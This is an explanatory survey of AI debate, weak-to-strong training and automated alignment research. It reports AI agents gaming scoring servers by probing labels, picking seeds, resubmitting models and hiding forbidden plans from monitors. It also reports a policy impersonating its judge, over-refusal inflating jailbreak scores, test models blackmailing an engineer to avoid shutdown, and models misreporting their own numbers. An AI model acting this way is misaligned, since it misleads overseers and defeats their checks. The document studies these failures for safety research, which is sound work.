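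A newer protocol makes the same condition easier to see. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice lists two-thirds of the papers as meeting both conditions. If the claim is false, at most half do, so at least a quarter of the papers on her list are wrongly included, and Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she instead lists only 50 of 99 papers, a single mistake would reverse the result, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

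If checking a paper requires a second debate of the same kind, and that debate requires a third, Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in 64. Repeating the whole process 300 times would catch a lie about 99% of the time. Checking everything would instead mean checking 970,299 end points, if each claim splits into 99 sub-claims at each of the three levels. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which the earlier protocol didn't guarantee. The paper describing the protocol proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such problems if it treats human judgement as a black box.

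In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. They show how a judge can instead question a single untrusted model and spot-check its answers, provided that the conclusion would still hold if a small share of them were wrong.

All these guarantees depend on the underlying human judgements. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists systematic human error as an open problem for debate, because a dishonest debater could steer towards questions that people reliably get wrong. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that debaters can lead the judge to the right verdict with accurate statements and still mislead the judge about something else by choosing which true things to mention.

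### Helpers, critics and provers

Two methods related to debate also break up the supervisor's task. Iterated amplification, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it, builds a training signal for hard questions by combining answers to easier ones. At first, a person combines them. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains models to help people evaluate other models. To train a model that writes long technical reports, one might first train helper models to check its citations and recompute its figures, since people can judge those tasks directly. People then rate the reports with the helpers' assistance, and a reward model trained on those ratings is used to train the report writer, which can then help evaluate harder work. If a helper consistently missed some type of error, every reward that depended on its checks would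 fail to account for that error.

A critique model is a simpler helper that reads a piece of work and lists its faults. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, summarise earlier experiments in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise, so better models don't automatically make supervision easier. Developers have already used critique models at scale. Li, Xun and colleagues mention training for mathematical proofs in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the critique.

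Prover-verifier games (Kirchner et al., 2024) train a model to write solutions that are easier to follow, so that a weaker model can check them. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, while a larger prover learns to write both correct solutions that the verifier accepts and incorrect ones that it also accepts. The verifier is trained on problems with known answers, so the method helps with other work only if the prover's solutions stay clear there too.

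### Debate experiments before 2025

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer while the judge asks questions. Many early experiments used questions about a story that the debaters could read but the judge could not. In 2022, short debates between people didn't improve judges' accuracy. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy when debaters could quote from the hidden story. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the consultants in these comparisons had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and that human consultants often misled judges by obscuring the relevant evidence.

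When judges could see all the material, the benefit of debate mostly shrank or disappeared. Part of the early success may therefore have come from debaters finding useful quotations, which doesn't help a judge who has all the evidence but can't follow it.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested this harder case with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In the debates, a strong model proposed a solution, a copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The baseline was a consultancy in which the proposer defended its own answer, so no model had to argue for a claim it had assessed as false. The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

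| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairings, debate cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, the more valuable kind of improvement for training. In those pairings, the critic told right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge did, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer could easily measure whether it outperforms the judge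 and whether the judge checks its claims. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit.

### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study with people, with decisions from 507 judges. The questions were about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. In the debate group, judges chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single consultant, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

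This is good evidence that debate can move people towards the truth, but 57.6% is not much better than chance. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Weighted votes among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

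Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%. When similar AI judges discussed a case among themselves, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer did.

### Training with debate

Those experiments tested debate on finished models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to set the reward during training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge, and used the answer key only for measurement. In the baseline, the policy played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge voted on it eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, Alice received a reward of 0.75. In the debate version, the same policy also played Bob, who criticised the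 solution before the vote and received one minus Alice's reward, or 0.25 in this example.

Without a critic, the policy soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and the policy kept its accuracy. Its peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a policy trained on the answer key. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because without an answer key a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop the baseline run in time.

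Bob, the critic, did not act as the honest adviser that the theory describes. When the researchers didn't limit his length, he won almost every debate because the judge found very long arguments persuasive. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. The prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training he rarely did, because he got no reward for it. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, Bob often invented quotations. Giving Alice a rebuttal then brought her accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge.

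The researchers also used the true answers to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth. Bob learned this only slowly, though a separate test confirmed that he could learn to recognise correct solutions. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic increasingly fooled the judge. Kenton and colleagues think the easier problems in that experiment may explain the difference. Neither experiment tested the fuzzy tasks that debate is mainly for.

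### Weak-to-strong training

Researchers can also leave the supervisor weak and study whether a stronger model can learn the intended behavior from poor supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained the large model on correct labels to get a performance ceiling for comparison.

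Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the large model trained on weak labels reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A PGR of zero means the large model did no better than its supervisor.

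PGR depends heavily on its endpoints. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, but they measured the gap from the baseline's 72.6%. The original definition uses the judge's own 66.7% as the floor, which gives 76% for debate and 56% for the baseline. PGR can also be high when the improvement is tiny, if the supervisor was already close to the ceiling.

On 22 language tasks, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the performance gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. With the smallest supervisor, the median was only about 25%, but adding a training term that reinforced the large model's own confident predictions raised it to nearly 80%. In chess, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but training a chain of gradually larger models, each supervising the next, improved it. The large model usually recovered only about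 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, which is the task closest to how developers align models.

The usual explanation for any recovery is that the large model already understands the task from its earlier training, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to do. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) builds this assumption into a mathematical model. As with noisy rewards, the kind of error also matters. The large model recovered more when the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate, but it began to copy them if it trained too long. Stopping at the best moment raised PGR by 15 percentage points on language tasks, but the researchers needed the correct labels to identify that moment.

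Later work has improved the method without removing this dependence. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found in image recognition that PGR fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict which weak labels are right, keeps only those labels, and reports results nearly as good as training on correct labels. But training this network requires examples with known answers, which may not exist for tasks that people can't judge. A program can compute PGR whenever correct labels exist, so AI agents have also been able to work on raising it by themselves.

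### What the analogy leaves out

A small model is a convenient substitute for a human supervisor, but Burns and colleagues identify two differences that probably make their results look too good. One is that future models will have learned a great deal about how people think, so they may easily predict what a human would say and give that answer instead of the true one. A large model is much less likely to have learned the habits of a small one. In their experiments, larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but this trend might not hold for human mistakes.

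The large models' training data also included many examples of people doing these tasks well, so their supervisors only had to draw out abilities that people had already demonstrated in text. Knowledge that no person has might be harder to draw out.

The students in these experiments also had no apparent motive to hide what they knew. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) discusses exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Weak labels would not detect this, and debate is vulnerable to it too.

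Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and policy have similar designs and training data, unlike a person and a superhuman system. But they suggest that developers may use each generation of models to supervise the next, in which case a weaker model judging a stronger one would be the real situation rather than a stand-in for human oversight. People would then have to judge whether they could trust the first supervisor in the chain and each one after it.

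## Automated alignment research on measurable problems

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which teams of these agents worked on problems where a program could score every attempt. In the April study, the problem was weak-to-strong training, and the score was the performance gap recovered (PGR). In the August study, the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. In both studies, the agents' best methods scored well above the human baselines, and some agents cheated.

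### One research cycle

Suppose the problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way when a user insists on something false. In the August set-up, an agent first reads a survey of earlier work and a leaderboard of the methods other agents have tried. It then chooses an idea, such as training on conversations in which the user objects and the preferred reply keeps to the right answer. It writes a training program, runs it for about half an hour, and sends the trained model to a separate evaluator, which returns a score. The agent posts the score and its code where the other agents can read them, then begins again in a fresh session with a file of notes on what it has already tried.

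The August agents proposed 1,601 methods. A person who spent an hour judging each one would need about 40 working weeks, and the agents need each result before they can decide what to try next. This kind of research therefore depends on automated scoring.

A model judge could read the agents' write-ups, but such grades are unreliable. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing machine learning papers, cites a case in which model reviewers gave AI-generated papers 6.1 out of 10 and human reviewers gave them 3.8. In another case, the share of generated papers rated comparable to the human original ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on the judging model. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three agents on open-ended research in 13 areas of computer science. The agents' main weakness was experimental rigour, and some of their results were fabricated. Because a judge that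 reads only the paper can't check whether an experiment took place, it depends on the agent's description in a way that an evaluator that runs the trained model does not.

### Nine agents on weak-to-strong training

The April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a model with 0.5 billion parameters as the weak teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. The teacher labelled which of two chatbot responses was better, and the agents had to train the student without seeing any correct labels. The agents sent the student's predictions on a test set to a remote server, which returned the PGR.

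For a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents worked several times as many hours as the two people, who were adapting existing methods instead of inventing new ones. The comparison therefore shows what $18,000 of agent time can achieve on such a problem, but not that agents do better research per hour than people.

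Some of the agents' methods were simple. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, and then on all of them at half the learning rate. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, collected the untrained student's preferences under several differently worded prompts. It used these answers to estimate how likely the teacher was to be wrong on each example, and trained the student on the resulting probabilities. It then used the trained student to revise the probabilities and trained again.

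The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human PGR. Prescribing a fixed workflow also hurt performance, because it made agents run full experiments before they had quickly checked whether an idea was sound.

### How well the methods transferred

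The researchers then applied the two best methods to two new tasks, judging whether mathematics answers and computer programs were correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code result was still about double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code.

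A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced a gain of 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies the method as the one with a PGR of 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out Sonnet 4's own preferences poorly, because they only asked it to answer "A" or "B" without reasoning first. One trial of one method can't show that the agents' ideas fail at scale, but it does mean that the evidence for them comes entirely from small models.

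### The cheating in April

On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On the code task, agents grouped the programs by which model had written them and worked out which groups were usually correct, and they also ran the programs against tests.

Running the tests, as a sensible programmer would, counts as cheating here only because the weak teacher stands in for a person who has no other way to check the work.

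Agents also took correct labels from the scoring server. Suppose the test set has 1,000 examples, the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. Changing one prediction from wrong to right raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and the PGR by 0.005. An agent that changes a single prediction and sees the score rise has learned the correct label. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. Another trick was to try many random seeds (the numbers that determine the random parts of training) and keep the model that scored best. In the most extreme case, an agent used that model to train the next set of models and repeated the process.

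The researchers had allowed unlimited submissions. A cap stopped these tricks only when it was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring in effect meant the test set was used to choose methods. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, and the results on mathematics and code are better evidence that the methods work.

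The test sets for these tasks included harder or different questions meant to expose methods that had only learned quirks of the training data. Shortcuts on mathematics and code passed anyway, because the harder questions had the same quirks. The researchers had not predicted any of the tricks.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents a broader problem. For each of ten failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, so most methods used training data made partly from the target model's own responses. The table shows how much the best method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

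| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
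| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Each figure combines three to five benchmarks. For a benchmark $b$, the share of the gap closed is

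$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b},$$

and the overall score is the geometric mean $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}$. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of only 43%. If it makes no progress on the third, its score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by specialising in the easiest benchmark.

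The researchers also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains persisted when the researchers repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

### The comparison with human researchers

The human baseline was 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to specify a training method, which the research team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On jailbreaks, for instance, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%.

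Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, for two reasons. First, the agents saw a score after every attempt, while the people could not test and revise their ideas. Second, the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so part of its lead is luck. The lack of feedback was especially harmful under the scoring rule, because an idea that failed on one benchmark scored zero and its author could not fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. The researchers add that staff at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

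For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would when asked neutrally. The agents' method also included pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement. These pairs were meant to teach the model to correct false statements without contradicting true statements too.

In a comparison of 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that did not, the human idea did not improve the agents' results. In a separate test, giving each of the five agents a different human idea made the search more varied at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. Every run began with a survey of published human research, so these results don't show that human ideas are useless.

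The researchers propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the most promising ones. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, not counting training hardware, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

### What each check rules out

The August team surrounded the agents with several checks, some of which prevent the tricks seen in April.

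Before training, an agent must write a short paper explaining the method, its data and why it should work. The system then freezes the paper so the agent can't invent a new rationale after seeing the score. Freezing doesn't correct for repeated attempts, because an agent can write 150 honest papers and the best-scoring one may still have scored highest by chance.

A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code before it runs. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or take training data from the agent itself or a larger model. A second monitor compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ in any important way. Approval applies only to the exact code reviewed, so an agent can't get a harmless version approved and then run a different one. However, a monitor built on the same model as the agents may well fail to recognise the same kinds of rule-breaking that they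 do.

The evaluator runs separately and accepts a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so an agent can't discover the answers by changing one prediction at a time, as happened in April. The hidden data belongs to a user account that agents don't have permission to read, and the evaluator returns only overall scores. An agent can still submit the same model twice to try for a better score.

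The check on general ability can miss large drops. It uses 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts that test whether a model follows precise instructions. It rejects a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lies entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 questions and a score near 70%, each interval extends about six points either way, so a model can lose about 12 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The model trained with the method that closed 96% of the gap on reward hacking also lost 10 points in mathematics. Any one of these drops could be noise, but instruction-following scores are unlikely to have fallen in all ten runs by chance.

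Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged. In a later version, they dropped "reliably" from the title, which became *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and wrote that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

The hidden benchmark catches methods that work only on the benchmarks where the agents are trying to improve scores. It has to test the same underlying cause in a different setting. The one for prompt injection, for example, tests an agent that uses tools. Some hidden benchmarks are closer to the visible ones, such as the one for power seeking, which uses different games from the same collection. The researchers used the hidden scores to choose which leading method to test further, so those scores aren't an independent test of that method.

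People still decide what all these benchmarks measure. For each candidate benchmark, the team read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to confirm that the labels were right and that the test elicited the intended behaviour. Some of the benchmarks rely on a model judge, so the judge's weaknesses can affect their scores.

### Petri as an independent audit

Because of this selection, the researchers also tested the methods with Petri, which played no part in choosing them. Petri is an open-source tool in which one model audits another through conversation. In this study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a new scenario to provoke the failure, talked to the target model for one, three or five turns, and scored the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10 (worst). Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

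Petri can reveal a method that fits the format of the benchmarks without changing the behaviour, because each scenario is new. But the same model wrote the scenarios and graded the responses, so a failure that its scenarios don't provoke, or that it doesn't recognise, would go unnoticed. The conversations are also short compared with the work that AI agents do.

The audits suggest that much of the agents' later progress may have had little value. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from four places on the leaderboard. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 (lower is better), one of the worst methods 8.1, a mid-ranked one 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. Four methods on each of two failures are too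 few to show whether gains stop there, and Chen and colleagues leave the question open. The deception result also shows that a method can gain slightly on the benchmarks and still make the model worse.

### Optimising a single benchmark

The researchers tested whether several benchmarks were necessary by having a team work on prompt injection with only one. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the other two, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning it made the model worse on the second.

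They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, scoring each team on a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but the average change on the tests it hadn't seen was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model can also score well on a single jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything. The researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%. Without the check on harmless requests, the agents' highest-scoring method would have produced a model that was almost useless.

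### When the audit becomes the target

In two larger experiments, the researchers used Petri itself as the score. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one.

Over-refusal was again the main obstacle. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 overall, while a rejected method scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten failures. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 were at least partly for over-refusal. Reducing one failure rarely made another significantly worse, so the main trade-off was between safety scores and willingness to help.

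Claude Sonnet 5 then worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried over 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit with only about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after full production training, closed 72%.

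This is closer to how a company might use such agents, but it is weaker evidence of real improvement than the main experiments. The agent optimised for the same kind of audit that then measured its success, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The researchers rejected methods that made the model more likely to suspect it was being tested, which guards against one way of gaming the audit. They note that the result covers only the ten failures and doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace alignment training as a whole.

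### The cheating in August

After each run, a monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious. Claude confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one cheating entry, a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

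The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor detected. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent optimising harder for its score might tamper with the evaluation or select favourable runs. They suggest using automated researchers to improve monitoring, since monitoring also has benchmarks.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces one such benchmark, HackBench, which tests whether a monitor can find cheating in the complete record of a research run. The monitor has to identify the exact commands involved, such as an edit that makes the grader keep the best random seed instead of the average.

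### Results from other research loops

Other experiments in 2026 found much more cheating where the environment allowed it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the visible score but ruined performance on hidden data. Telling the agents not to cheat lowered the cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points on average, leaving it above 50%. This is consistent with the 2.4% rate in Anthropic's study, where the researchers had tried to remove the shortcuts. The comparison suggests that the checks did much to keep that rate low, and that it might be higher in a less protected environment.

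Telling agents about a hidden test may prevent cheating better than telling them not to cheat. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two agents worked separately on the same task with recordings of Quran recitation. One gave up some of its score to keep its solution general, while the other memorised the examples used for scoring. When the instructions disclosed that there was also a hidden test set, the memorising stopped and the difference in scores disappeared. This is plausibly because the disclosure changed what would earn a good score, whereas memorising would still raise the score if the agents were only told not to cheat. The study covers only two agents and one task.

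A check can also measure a result where people will use it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) did this for kernels, the small programs that do calculations on a graphics chip. The agents optimised a kernel's speed in isolation, and the researchers then ran it while training a real model. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that gain, or crashed, in training.

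An equivalent test for alignment would be to observe a model over months of ordinary use, which takes far longer than running a kernel. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a commercial model would normally undergo. Anthropic has released the software behind the August study, so other groups can check this and repeat the original experiments.

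The time needed to test a method limits which failures the agents can work on. A team of five typically tried 150 to 200 methods in at most 48 hours because each method needed only about half an hour of training and a quick evaluation. If a failure appeared only after an AI agent had worked for two days, each researcher agent would have time for one attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore expect alignment research to progress more slowly than work on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They propose training models to predict which experiments will succeed, so that agents run only the most promising ones.

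## Can automatic checks carry alignment research as a whole?

Anthropic's agents could work largely alone because people had already chosen the benchmarks. But Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and a benchmark score doesn't establish whether a more capable model is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argue that nobody has a reliable way to check that judgement. If developers let AI agents make it anyway, they could deploy a dangerous model while believing it is safe.

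### The argument

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps researchers align the next. The work on each new agent ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the agent, which then helps assess its successor. People do most of the judging at first and less with each generation.

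This plan could fail because an agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next model. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming. They still expect trouble, for these reasons:

1. Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable model is aligned, so researchers measure proxies, such as its score on an honesty test.
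2. Deciding what the proxies imply is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. Agents trained on that judgement will make errors that people miss, and these will be harder to find than the errors in human research.
4. In most fields later results expose such errors, but here the first clear sign could be a catastrophe.

They conclude that agents must do these tasks well the first time, and that no existing training method ensures this. They argue that the plan could fail in this way but don't estimate how likely that is.

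### Feedback that is too dangerous to collect

If a model could do catastrophic harm, a developer can't measure its behavior directly, because that would mean giving it a real chance to seize power. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but the result may not carry over to people.

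Researchers trying to make AI more capable face the same trade-off in a milder form. They may struggle to say whether an idea is good, but they can eventually see whether it improved a benchmark score, much as a business can see whether an idea made a profit. For alignment, the most direct experiment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, which Griffin calls "unsafe to verify". Griffin thinks much depends on whether alignment researchers can find tasks whose feedback is both fairly safe and fairly direct. Otherwise AI agents might speed up work on capabilities far more than work on alignment, and researchers could run out of time to solve alignment even if it is solvable.

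In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that poor evaluation also holds back other kinds of research, which gives companies strong reasons to improve it. One commenter on the essay replied that companies can often avoid the problem by waiting to see the outcome. An investor with no skill in judging business plans could give an AI agent $100,000 and promise to reward it if it makes a billion dollars, but only after lawyers and accountants have spent a year looking for wrongdoing. Waiting does not work for alignment if the bad outcome is that the agent takes control. Carlsmith's point still applies to science and engineering, where companies often can't wait years for a result.

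Some safe and direct feedback exists today. When Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises, Anthropic learned something about their alignment that it had not learned from any proxy, and it could investigate and respond. Developers would learn much less from such incidents about a model that would behave badly only once it was capable enough to succeed. So the argument is weaker for the first few generations of the plan than for later ones.

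### Do alignment tests measure alignment?

Researchers can compare proxies with one another, though not with the ground truth. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues did this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes took harmful actions in fictional test scenarios, including one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated examples of a model resisting temptation in similar scenarios, and its rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

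Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Anthropic used such scenarios to train its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

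Training worked better with a different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model had nothing to gain and no action to take. Three million tokens of this material improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's audit. The researchers could not have distinguished the two kinds of training by the original test score. They could do so only because they had an audit that neither kind resembled, and that audit is also a proxy with blind spots.

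A test can also mislead if the model guesses what it is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, although the usual worry is that models behave better when they suspect they are being watched. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring changed its success rate substantially, and true and false descriptions had opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A test score may therefore partly reflect whether the model guessed the test's purpose correctly.

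The newest models may respond more strongly to being told that a task is a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts and Fable 5.2 in 34%. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rates fell to 53% and 7%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

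In some attempts at peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers its own code used. An automatic grader flagged these attempts as cheating, but peralice first took the flags for grader errors, so the model seemed almost perfectly honest until a closer reading. The model also exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary programming task. Its near-perfect behaviour on most of the benchmark was therefore a poor guide to its honesty elsewhere.

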